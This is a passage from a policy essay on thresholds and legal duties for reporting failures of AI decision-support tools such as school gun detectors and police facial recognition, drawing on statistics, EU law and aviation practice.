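Rate thresholds have the fewest gaps in the table, and grid operators already calculate misoperation rates. However, a site with few alerts has too little data to calculate a reliable rate.

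### Whether a recurring fault is one incident or many

HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, describes a petrochemical plant where one alarm sounded 921 times in seven days, or about once every 11 minutes. An engineer would probably count this as one fault, but it interrupted the operators 921 times. Whether it exceeds a count threshold therefore depends on whether the threshold counts faults or interruptions.

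Sidhu and colleagues list this among the open problems of AI incident governance. They also ask how to count the harm when one model affects many people or runs in many separate deployments. Public registers do not handle this consistently. The OECD's monitor covers six months of police camera operations in Croydon, south London, in a single entry, *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026).

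The number of database entries can differ greatly from the number of events they describe. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 2025 entries described many people, and the 12 entries together covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 harmful conversations.

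*Questions and Answers on Trend Reporting* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of national representatives, proposes a more workable rule. A manufacturer that has reported a rise in one type of event would add to the same report if it finds more affected products or a different cause, and would start a separate report if a new type of event becomes reportable.

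A deployer of AI could do much the same if its log already groups repeats of each fault under one entry. It would count every occurrence towards the threshold but file one report per fault and update it as needed. If a system mistook umbrellas for rifles forty times in a week, the count would exceed a threshold of seven, but the deployer would file only one report.

The threshold should also apply to the total across all entries. Otherwise a provider could split seven false alarms into three for tripods, two for umbrellas and two for crisp packets, and no group would be large enough to report.

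### Seven false alarms in a week

Suppose that a provider expects its gun detector to give two false alarms a week at each school, and a school has to report any week with seven or more. Even if nothing is wrong, a school will occasionally reach seven by chance. The Poisson distribution shows how often, provided that the false alarms occur independently and at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly *k* false alarms in a week is:

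λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

With λ = 2, the probabilities of 0 to 6 events in a week add up to about 99.55%, which leaves about 0.45% for seven or more. A school whose system is working properly will therefore file a spurious report about once in 220 weeks, which is tolerable for one school. But with 200 such schools, the regulator will receive about one spurious report a week (200 × 0.45% = 0.9).

A higher trigger reduces spurious reports, but real faults take longer to detect. The table assumes 200 schools and a fault that doubles one school's false alarms to four a week.

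| Report due at | Spurious reports a year from 200 sound schools | Average time to notice the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more in a week | 47 | 9 weeks |
| 8 or more in a week | 11 | 20 weeks |
| 9 or more in a week | 2 or 3 | 47 weeks |
| 17 or more in four weeks | 10 | 9 weeks |

The last row uses a four-week window, over which the expected number is eight. Random variation is smaller relative to that number, so a doubling is easier to detect. The four-week rule produces about as few spurious reports as a weekly trigger of eight and detects the doubling in less than half the time, if the fault starts at the beginning of a window. However, it can be slower to detect large faults. If false alarms jump to 20 a week, a weekly rule will almost certainly detect the change at the end of the first week, while a school that counts every four weeks may not find out until the end of the month.

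All these figures assume that false alarms are independent, but glare from a low sun can easily cause several together. If every cause produced two alerts, with the average still at two a week, the chance of reaching seven in a week would rise from 0.45% to 1.9%, and the 200 schools would file about four spurious reports a week. It would therefore be sensible to check a trigger against a few months of real data before making it binding.

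Separate thresholds for each school can also miss a fault that affects every school slightly. If a software update adds one false alarm a week at each of the 200 schools, only about seven schools will reach the trigger in the first week. Together, the schools will have about 600 false alarms instead of the expected 400. The standard deviation of the total is 20, so the excess is ten standard deviations, and a provider that pooled the figures could detect the fault within a week.

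### Cumulative-sum charts

A weekly trigger ignores everything that happened in earlier weeks. Six false alarms a week for a month would never reach a trigger of seven, although such a run is extremely unlikely at a school that expects two. A cumulative-sum chart, a method from industrial quality control, solves this by carrying part of each week's result forward. In the school example it could work like this:

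1. The running total starts at zero.
2. Each week, the school adds the number of false alarms and subtracts an allowance of three.
3. If the total falls below zero, the school resets it to zero, so that a quiet spell cannot offset a later problem.
4. When the total reaches eight, the school files a report and starts again from zero.

The allowance lies between the expected rate (two) and the rate the school wants to notice (four). The total tends to fall back to zero at the expected rate but grows by about one a week at the higher rate.

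| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

This school has to report in week 6, although no single week had seven false alarms. Under the same assumptions as before, 200 schools with sound systems would file about five spurious reports a year, and a doubling in false alarms would take about eight weeks to notice on average. The weekly trigger of seven takes slightly longer to detect a doubling and produces about nine times as many spurious reports. The chart also detects sudden faults, since a week with 20 false alarms would take the total past eight at once.

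The same chart can track timeouts, abstentions or the system errors that a blind review confirms. It needs a good estimate of the expected rate. If a large school normally has three false alarms a week and its chart is set for two, the total will drift upwards by chance and produce more than one spurious report a year. The chart also doesn't show the cause of a rise, and false alarms may rise only because someone has lowered the cut-off.

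### Trend reporting in EU medical-device law

EU medical-device law already includes a duty to report trends. Article 88 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to report "any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity" of non-serious incidents and of expected side effects. The duty applies only if the increase could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk, and if the resulting risks are, or threaten to become, unacceptable when weighed against the benefits.

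The manufacturer decides what counts as an increase. Its technical documentation and product information specify how often it expects such incidents, and its monitoring plan sets the statistical method and the observation period. Authorities can assess a trend report themselves and require the manufacturer to act.

Article 83 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/746 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), a parallel rule for diagnostic tests, is closer to the problem of false alarms. It covers a significant increase in "expected erroneous results" compared with the test's stated performance. The wording does not seem to require an unacceptable risk as well. MDCG gives a rise in false positives or false negatives as an example. A similar rule for gun detectors would treat some false alarms as normal but require a report when they exceeded the provider's stated rate.

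Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should also count events worldwide when they look for a trend, and notify the authorities in each European country where the events occurred. A worldwide count suits AI products, because a school in Maryland and one in Florida may run the same model. The manufacturer has to complete a preliminary analysis, including any information on the possible cause, before it files the first report. This prevents reports based only on noise, but gives a slow manufacturer a reason to delay.

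Article 88 would do little about a product that was poor from the start. Baltimore City's scanners flag about 30% of entries, and if the documentation gave that rate, there would be no increase to report. Gradual decline can also go unreported if the manufacturer keeps updating the expected rate. A detector that starts with two false alarms a week and gets 20% worse every year will have about five a week after five years, but if each year's rate becomes the next year's expected rate, each rise may be too small to look significant. A later section discusses how to revise thresholds without losing the original baseline.

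MDCG's treatment of new types of event carries a similar risk. When a manufacturer meets an event that its risk analysis did not cover, it has to analyse the event and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. From then on the event counts as expected, and the manufacturer has to quantify it and watch for a trend. This is reasonable for a rare side effect, but in AI it could turn a newly discovered weakness, such as mistaking clarinets for guns, into part of the normal error rate without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

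### Alarm limits in control rooms

Refineries and chemical plants instead base their thresholds on how many alarms a person can handle. The main guide is Publication 191, which EEMUA, a British association of industrial companies, published in 1999. A US standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009. ABB, a maker of control systems, cites two of the guide's limits: an average of less than one alarm in ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset. According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, both publications and the international standard IEC 62682 put the most an operator can manage over the long term at 12 alarms an hour. The figures are consistent, because 12 an hour is two in ten minutes, the top of EEMUA's "manageable" range of one to two.

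*Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), defines an alarm flood as a period with more alarms than the operator can handle, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Separate start and end limits are useful for any alarm log because, with a single limit, a rate hovering around ten would be counted as several floods.

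The limits are achievable, but many plants have not met them. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) examined 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. About a third met the limit of one alarm in ten minutes and another quarter were in the manageable range, leaving roughly 40% above both. EEMUA published a fourth edition of its guide, *Alarm Systems*, in November 2024.

Excessive alarms can have serious consequences. In September 1998, explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two people and cut the gas supply to Melbourne for two weeks. HPOG reports that investigators found that the operators routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day. The limit of 12 alarms an hour is equal to 288 a day, so even an ordinary day at Longford exceeded it. During one incident the operators received 8,500 alarms, about 12 a minute.

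A limit of this kind counts every alarm, true or false, so a deployer can apply it without checking which alarms were true. Baltimore City's scanners give about 4,200 alerts a morning at 27 schools, or about 156 per school. If students arrive over 90 minutes and four staff do the searches, each handles more than four alerts every ten minutes, over twice the rate the industrial guide calls manageable. Searching a bag is simpler than diagnosing a fault in a refinery, so the schools may need a different limit. But unlike the share of false alerts, a limit per person would show whether the staff can still search properly.

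People may not accept the alarms even when their number stays within the limit. After the FAA restored the altitude warning on Guam, it gave about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes. That is far below any industrial limit, but controllers could still have found it intolerable if hardly any of the alarms were justified. A deployer therefore needs one limit on the number of alarms per person and another on the share that are false.

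### The denominator problem

Baltimore County's 12 false gun alerts a day amount to one per camera about every 19 months. If each camera examined one image a second around the clock, the rate would be about one false alert per 50 million images. A provider could truthfully quote either figure without disclosing how often a school's staff will have to deal with a false alert.

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls the lack of a denominator for reported AI harms the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more of the failures, or organisations may be using twice as many systems. The count alone doesn't show which. Self-driving cars are an exception because regulators can compare crashes with miles driven. In hiring, Santoro cites an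 estimate that 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track applicants, but nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

Even when the data exist, someone has to choose a denominator. Santoro's candidates come from healthcare, but they have close equivalents in child protection. An agency could divide its errors by the number of scores the tool produced, including those nobody looked at, by the number of decisions in which a worker saw a score and responded, or by the number of families whose cases involved the tool in some way. The first choice will usually give the lowest error rate. The second is probably best for a deployer's log, because it counts the occasions when a wrong score could have influenced somebody.

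Mengesha and colleagues try to separate the frequency of harm from the amount of use, which they call exposure. Their method has three steps:

1. The analyst asks a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, which events to count and over what period.
2. The analyst estimates the total harm and the total exposure in two successive periods.
3. The analyst compares how fast each has grown. If harm has grown faster than exposure, harm per unit of exposure has increased.

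| | Exposure is rising | Exposure is falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure is rising | Escalating: urgent attention | Concentrating: targeted measures |
| Harm per exposure is falling | Mitigating: close monitoring | Receding: continue the present strategy |

The estimates may come from an authoritative record, a combination of partial sources or expert opinion. If experts cannot agree, or if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should decline to classify the trend. Mengesha and colleagues regard declining to classify as itself a finding, and it is better than treating missing data as evidence of safety.

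The label "mitigating" can still be falsely reassuring. If use of a system grows tenfold while harm per use halves, five times as many people are harmed. The framework also compares only two periods, so it can help interpret records but cannot replace a weekly trigger.

### Facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. Their latest annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025, and they had not published another by November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned, a rate of 0.0003%. There were 2,077 alerts in total,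 from 203 deployments (Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*).

| Denominator | Number | False alerts as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | More than 3 million | 0.0003%, or 1 in 300,000 |
| Alerts issued | 2,077 | 0.48%, or 1 in 208 |
| Deployments | 203 | 4.9%, or 1 in 20 |

The rate per alert is over 1,400 times the rate per face, though both describe the same ten mistakes. A passer-by who wants to know the risk of a mistaken stop needs the rate per face, while an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the rate per alert. Neither rate shows how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

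Newer figures are similar. The force counted 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in 2025 (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*), and South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that 0.56% of that year's alerts were false. The Croydon pilot, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, produced one false alert among more than 470,000 people, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. At the annual report's rate, there would have been one or two.

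On this evidence the system now performs well by either measure, though it has not always done so. Big Brother Watch (2023), a campaign group that opposes the technology, describes a deployment at Oxford Circus in February 2020 that scanned 8,600 faces and gave seven false alerts and one correct one. Only 0.081% of the faces led to a false alert, but 87.5% of the alerts were false. The group fairly objected to the rate per face, because that rate would have been the same if the system had correctly identified nobody.

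That has since happened to another force, British Transport Police. It scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and had one alert, which was false (Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*). The trial had a lower false-alert rate per face scanned than the Metropolitan Police, but its rate per alert was 100%. A single alert is far too few to estimate how accurate later ones will be. The force said it had begun with a limited watchlist, and the base-rate formula shows that a larger share of alerts will be false when there are fewer wanted people in a crowd.

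The Metropolitan Police's record also shows why a count needs a denominator. Big Brother Watch lists seven false alerts in 2020 and 12 in 2025, while the rate fell from about 800 per million faces at Oxford Circus to about four per million. Mengesha and colleagues would classify this fall as mitigating. South West Londoner reports that the force planned to double its deployments. If a regulator required a report at 20 false alerts a year and ten were expected, the count would reach 20 by chance in about one year in 290. If deployments doubled with no change in accuracy, it would do so in about half of all years.

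Both rates rely on the police having classified the alerts correctly. Big Brother Watch says that its observers saw people trigger alerts without being stopped, and that police sometimes recorded these matches as true without checking. In the latest annual report, about 1,100 alerts were neither false nor followed by an arrest. Many of these were probably correct, since officers also use the system to check that registered sex offenders are obeying court orders. But if 5% of the alerts classed as correct were wrong, the share of false alerts would be about 5.5% instead of 0.48%. The rate per face would still be only about 0.004%, so the error would be easy to overlook in the figure the force prefers to publish.

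Eight of the ten people in the false alerts were black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called the sample very small and said that any imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant also depends on a denominator, the share of the people scanned who were black. If that share was half, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, but if it was 30%, this would happen less than 0.2% of the time. The police delete the biometric data of people who trigger no alert, so somebody would have to estimate the make-up of the crowds separately, for instance by counting a sample of passers-by at each site.

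### Who should set the expected rate

Every trend threshold compares the actual number of failures with an expected number, so whoever sets the expected number largely controls how many reports follow. The provider usually has the best data, because it can compare many sites and test a new version before release. It also has a motive to set the number high. If the provider in the school example documented an expected rate of four false alarms a week instead of two, a comparable trigger would be 11 a week. A school whose false alarms had doubled from two to four a week would then reach the trigger only about once in 350 weeks. Publishing the expected rate would counteract this motive, because a provider that admits to more false alarms than its competitors may lose sales.

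A deployer knows its own sites and has to deal with the errors, but it seldom has enough data. If the true rate is two a week, a 12-week trial will produce only about 24 false alarms, and the estimate could easily be anywhere between 1.2 and 2.8 a week. If the trial sets the standard, errors caused by any fault present during it will also be counted in the expected rate. A regulator is more independent and could set the same rate for everyone, but one rate would be too strict for a large school with hundreds of cameras and too lenient for a small one.

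It is probably best to divide the task among the provider, the deployer and the regulator. The provider would state an expected rate for each kind of failure, per alert and per unit of use, along with the cut-off and the conditions in which it measured the rate. The deployer would check that figure in its trial. It could tighten the figure for its own sites, but would need a documented reason to relax it. The regulator would set the rules for the calculation, including the denominator and the longest acceptable delay in noticing that the rate has doubled. It would also set an upper limit on the rate, because a steady but intolerable rate never triggers a trend report.

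Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that reports on clinical AI judges, which grade the output of other AI systems, state the trigger thresholds, what changes the monitoring can detect, and how quickly it can detect them. The same requirement would suit gun detectors and face matchers. If a provider had to publish, for example, that it takes an average of 47 weeks to notice a doubling, it would find it harder to defend a high threshold as a way to avoid unnecessary paperwork.

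The British government plans a new oversight body for police facial recognition that could use such figures and would have the power to pause deployments. The government also intends to require police forces to show through independent tests that the technology does not discriminate. Those tests could supply an expected rate that neither the police nor the provider had chosen. They would have to use the same match-score cut-off that officers use in the street, which for the Metropolitan Police is typically 0.64 and never below 0.6.

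## Who must report, to whom and how fast

A reporting threshold only works if someone who can see the failures must count them and report the total. With decision-support systems, no one has all the information. An officer who stops a man because of a false face match usually learns of the mistake within minutes, but the man may never learn why he was stopped. The police force can see how often this happens in its own area. The provider can compare all the forces that use the software, but only if they tell it which matches were wrong.

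Sidhu and colleagues likewise point out that the signs of AI incidents in general are spread across several organisations, so reports have to pass between them. Some reports are lost at each step. Suppose staff tell their employer about 70% of false matches, the employer passes 70% of those on to the provider, and the provider passes 70% of those on to a regulator. The regulator then hears of about 34%. A direct route from staff to the regulator would raise this to about 47%, even if staff used it for only one false match in five, assuming the two routes lose reports independently.

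### The EU chain, step by step

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to the provider's instructions, inform the provider "where relevant", and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, including data from deployers. The provider can therefore learn of an ordinary false alarm, but these two duties do not require the provider to report it to a public authority.

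One duty in Article 26 applies even before any harm has occurred. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is acceptable, it must tell the provider and the authority, and stop using the system. A series of false matches that repeatedly led to armed stops could meet that test. But having to switch off its software as soon as it reports a danger gives a police force a strong incentive to overlook dangers.

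The remaining reporting steps apply only if there is a serious incident. Suppose officers in an EU country injure a man while stopping him over a false match, and he has to stay in hospital.

1. The police force tells the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's draft guidance takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the force takes over the provider's duties.
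2. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, as soon as it has established that its system probably contributed. Article 73 of the AI Act allows at most 15 days from the moment the provider learns of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach that harms people across several EU countries.
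3. If the provider does not yet know enough, it can send an incomplete report on time and complete it later.
4. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. It must inform the authority before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The draft guidance counts software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files.
5. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of the report and notifies the European Commission at once.

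The fourth step matters for decision support because the quickest remedy is often to change the cut-off. Raising it the same evening may protect the next passer-by, but nobody can then reproduce the error unless someone has saved the old setting. The Act lets the provider make the change once it has told the authority.

If the officers had apologised and let the man go after ten minutes, none of these five steps would apply. The police are also exempt from giving the provider sensitive operational data, which could include the details that explain a false match.

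The authority that receives the report depends on how the system is used. Reports about police face matching will normally go to the data protection authority, and reports about a bank's loan scores to the financial supervisor. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act, including a person affected by a system, can complain to the market surveillance authority. However, a wrong output isn't necessarily a breach, and the person affected may not know that the system exists.

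School gun detectors may fall outside this reporting chain. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers admissions, student assessment and detecting cheating in tests, but doesn't mention security. A provider might still come under another heading, but a school can't be sure that the reporting duty protects it.

The duty is also narrower where other EU laws already require equivalent reports. Under the AI Act, providers of listed high-risk systems then have to report only breaches of fundamental rights. According to the Commission's draft, this applies to AI in water, gas, electricity and road traffic, and largely to credit scoring and insurance. This avoids duplicate reports but relies on the other laws covering the same failures.

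### When the EU duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

The regulation postpones the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set most of the duties, including Article 26. The postponement does not mention the chapter that contains Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a policy tracker, therefore treats both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. The Commission's original proposal had the same structure, and the European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, explains that such duties may formally apply but have no practical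 effect, because no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, also gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting. This reading is more convincing, because a duty on providers of high-risk systems cannot take effect until some systems count as high-risk.

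The guidance still appears to be a draft, so its 24-hour limits for deployers could change. The Act required the Commission to issue the guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published the draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 (European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025)). Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft on a page that already shows the new dates.

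Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer, because a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union goes by the date of the first unit, so a provider can keep selling an old model to new customers without taking on new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A police force could therefore use an unchanged face matcher for more than three and a half years from now before anyone has to report a serious incident under the Act, and a private lender could use an unchanged scoring tool indefinitely without triggering that duty. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements.

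The regulation also dropped the compulsory template that the Commission was to adopt for providers' monitoring plans. The Commission is instead due to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can fit their plans to their own organisations, but two providers of face matchers may count false matches differently, so their figures can't be compared.

### Rules for finance, networks and digital products

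Three other EU laws already require much faster reports. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The NIS2 Directive covers organisations in essential sectors such as energy, transport and water. The Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of hardware and software that connect to a network or another device.

| Law | What triggers a report | First notice | Later reports |
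|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 or 2 in the gravest cases | A complete report if the first was incomplete |
| DORA | Major incident in information technology | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and at most 24 hours after it learns of it | 72 hours after the first notice, then within a month |
| NIS2 | Significant incident | 24 hours | 72 hours after learning of it, then within a month of that report |
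| Cyber Resilience Act | Severe security incident or exploited vulnerability | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a final report |

These laws set faster deadlines but do not necessarily cover more AI failures. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A null output, such as a crash that leaves a water company without warnings, fits this definition because it affects availability. A false alarm from a working system does not fit, and neither does a loan score that a credit officer thinks absurd, because the service is available, the data are intact and nobody has broken in.

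Under DORA, an incident is normally major if it affects critical services and exceeds at least two thresholds, such as 10% of the clients who use the service, two hours' downtime of a critical function, or €100,000 in costs. A bank would probably have to report a three-hour outage of its scoring service that left a fifth of applicants without a decision. But if the service stayed up and gave the same fifth wrong scores, the bank might not have an incident in DORA's sense. If the authorities accept DORA as equivalent to the AI Act, the bank would have to report the wrong scores to the AI authorities only if they breached fundamental rights. Errors spread evenly over all kinds of applicants could therefore go unreported under both laws.

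AI law should copy DORA's rule on repeated failures, which has no equivalent in the AI Act. Incidents too small to report individually count as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent cause, and together pass the thresholds. A bank therefore can't avoid reporting just because its scoring service failed for an hour on each of several days rather than for one whole day.

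The Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of the four whose reporting duty took effect this autumn. Makers have had to report since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). An incident can be severe even if it is only "capable of negatively affecting" the protection of important data or functions, as Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains. If someone found a way to switch off a gun detector over the internet, its maker might have to report this within a day, even if no alert had failed yet. The law deals with security, so a badly set cut-off would not trigger the duty.

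### Aviation's list and its protection for reporters

EU aviation law instead bases the duty to report on a published list of events. Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and others to report any event on the list that may pose a significant safety risk. The list is long and mostly factual, and includes near collisions, bird strikes, and indicator faults that mislead the crew. A controller does not have to decide whether a near collision was a "serious incident", because near collisions are on the list.

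The person who noticed the event has 72 hours to report it, normally to their employer, and the employer has another 72 hours to inform the authority. If the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send a preliminary analysis within 30 days and the final results, in principle, within three months. Anyone can also report events that are not on the list, and each organisation must run a channel for these voluntary reports.

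Even so, the list treats some alarms much as the railways treat false activations. It includes genuine warnings from the system that tells pilots they are too close to the ground. That entry doesn't cover false warnings from the same system, though they may count as misleading faults, and pilots can always report them voluntarily. A list for AI decision support would need separate entries for false alarms that led to action and for warnings the system failed to give.

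Under the regulation, employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and states may not start proceedings over unintentional breaches that they learned of only through a report. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe, obvious disregard of risk. Names do not go into the national database. The EU AI Act has no equivalent. It extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, but a guard who reports a false alarm, or admits to having overlooked a cancellation, is usually not reporting a breach of the law. The principal at Kenwood High School, for example, needed the kind of protection that aviation staff have, because the principal was both the most useful witness to the failure and the person most likely to be blamed for it.

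NASA's confidential reporting system in the US depends on a similar exchange. A pilot sends a report with a detachable strip that has the pilot's name on it. Analysts read the report, may telephone the pilot with questions, then return the strip with a date stamp, so that NASA no longer knows who wrote the report. If the FAA later finds that the pilot unintentionally broke a rule, the stamped strip can spare the pilot a fine or a suspended licence, provided the pilot filed within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. In return, NASA receives information that sensors cannot record, such as why a crew disbelieved a warning. NASA warns users not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens, because people choose what to report.

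### The United States and twenty other jurisdictions

No general federal law in the US requires anyone to report a malfunction of an ordinary decision-support system. White House memoranda from 2024 required government contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies, as Wei and Heim note, but the Trump administration replaced those memoranda in April 2025. California's SB 53 requires reports within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but it does not cover ordinary decision-support systems.

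Some older US laws require notice to the person affected rather than to a regulator. A lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the assessment. An applicant who has never been bankrupt, but is told that a bankruptcy led to the refusal, can spot an error that neither the lender nor its software provider has noticed. If the applicant complains, the lender has to deal with the complaint, but nobody has to tell other lenders that use the same score.

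Reporting rules elsewhere are not much better. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) read the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no leading AI developer, and recorded missing provisions as carefully as existing ones. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas, one of which was serious-incident reporting, but only 22% of all the provisions they found were in binding law. They found no duty to report near misses in any of the twenty, and no way to combine related incidents that each fall below a threshold.

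The survey concerns general-purpose AI, so its percentages do not describe gun detectors or risk scores. Its finding that existing reporting duties mostly come from older regimes, and apply to the banks, platforms and other organisations those regimes already supervised, probably holds for these tools too. A bank would report a faulty scoring tool to the regulator that already supervises it. A school with a faulty gun detector often has no regulator to report to, because nobody supervised school cameras in this way before.

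### How much goes unreported

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents worldwide in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to figures that Schwab and colleagues cite. At the rate the students' lawyer gives, Baltimore County would have as many false gun alerts in about six school weeks.

Automatic monitoring would find more failures than a public register does. But even at cloud companies, which watch their systems closely, people reported 38.3% of the incidents that Yan and colleagues (2025) studied. The share that only people notice is probably larger in a school or a social-work office. The 38.3% figure leaves out incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed. So a duty to submit automatic logs would miss many failures unless staff could add their own reports.

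Voluntary reporting can work well. In the US, reporting a collision between an aircraft and a bird or other animal is largely voluntary, yet a study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of such collisions with commercial aircraft were reported. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% that the FAA had also received from other sources. The confidential programme for railways, by contrast, attracted very few companies.

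A bird strike leaves a dent or a carcass and nobody is to blame for it, whereas a railway that reports its own near miss may be admitting a mistake. False alarms from a gun detector are more like bird strikes, at least for the guard who receives them, so a simple voluntary channel might collect a good share of them. Ignored warnings, disabled alarms and wrong overrides are more like the railway's near miss, and people will probably seldom report them voluntarily unless reporters are strongly protected.

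A regulator with two reporting channels can estimate how many incidents go unreported. Suppose that deployers report 60 mistaken police stops in a year, officers report 40 through a confidential channel, and 20 stops appear in both. The deployers reported half of the stops that the officers reported. If they also reported half of all mistaken stops, there were about 120, of which the regulator knows of 80. The true number is likely to be higher, because the most dramatic stops tend to be reported through both channels and less noticeable ones are often missed by both. The regulator can match the reports only if the confidential channel keeps the time and place of each stop after removing the names.

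### Mandatory, voluntary or both

Neither kind of scheme is enough by itself. A voluntary scheme gives the regulator no basis for comparing providers, since the most careful providers will seem to have the most failures. A mandatory scheme produces more comparable figures but fewer candid explanations. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for separate goals. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes, each for a different group, such as pilots, flight attendants, technicians and airport staff.

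For decision support, a workable division would follow what each party knows:

- The deployer reports the short list of urgent events, such as an armed response to a false alert or the unannounced loss of a warning, to the provider and the authority within 72 hours.
- The provider sends the authority totals for all its customers every quarter, with separate figures for each site and version.
- Staff and affected people can report anything to a confidential channel, run by a body that cannot punish anyone.

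The 72-hour limit is a compromise. Suppose a faulty update reaches 200 sites and causes one mistaken armed response per site every 100 days, or two a day in total. If the first deployer takes 15 days to report the fault, about 30 more such responses will occur before anyone else hears of it, compared with about six if it takes 72 hours. A four-hour limit like DORA's would prevent most of those six, but a school has no night shift to write reports, and a short telephone notice would serve the same purpose.

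### Cost, duplication and liability

Staff time is a serious objection to reporting every failure separately. At half an hour per report, Baltimore County's estimated 2,160 false alerts in a school year would take 1,080 hours, more than half of one person's working year. If staff only add one line to a log saying what the camera had actually filmed, at a minute per alert, the work takes 36 hours, and the software can produce the totals. Small deployers need the provider to include the log in the product, because a charity with three caseworkers, for example, will not build one.

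Duplicate reporting is already a problem in Europe. If a failure at a water company also exposes customers' data, the company could have to file notices under NIS2, the EU's data protection law and, if the failure breaches fundamental rights, the AI Act. Each has its own form and deadline. The AI Act reduces duplication by dropping part of its own reporting duty, but this can leave some failures unreported, as with wrong loan scores. One form that goes to several authorities would be better. Makers of digital products already file reports under the Cyber Resilience Act through a single platform run by the EU's cybersecurity agency.

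Liability is harder to deal with. The students in Baltimore County are suing the provider and the school system, and their lawyers would want every earlier report of a false alarm. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to put as little as possible in writing. The FDA's rule that a report is not an admission of fault helps only a little, since a report can still show what the company knew and when.

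Full secrecy would go too far, because an injured student needs evidence. A reasonable compromise is to protect the report but not the facts behind it. A court could not use a guard's confidential account against the guard, but it could still order the district to hand over the image, the score and the log of who opened the alert. Companies would lose little, since those records exist whether or not anybody files a report. They might even gain, because a provider that can show it reported a fault and warned its customers is in a better position than one that kept quiet.

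### What a malfunction report should contain

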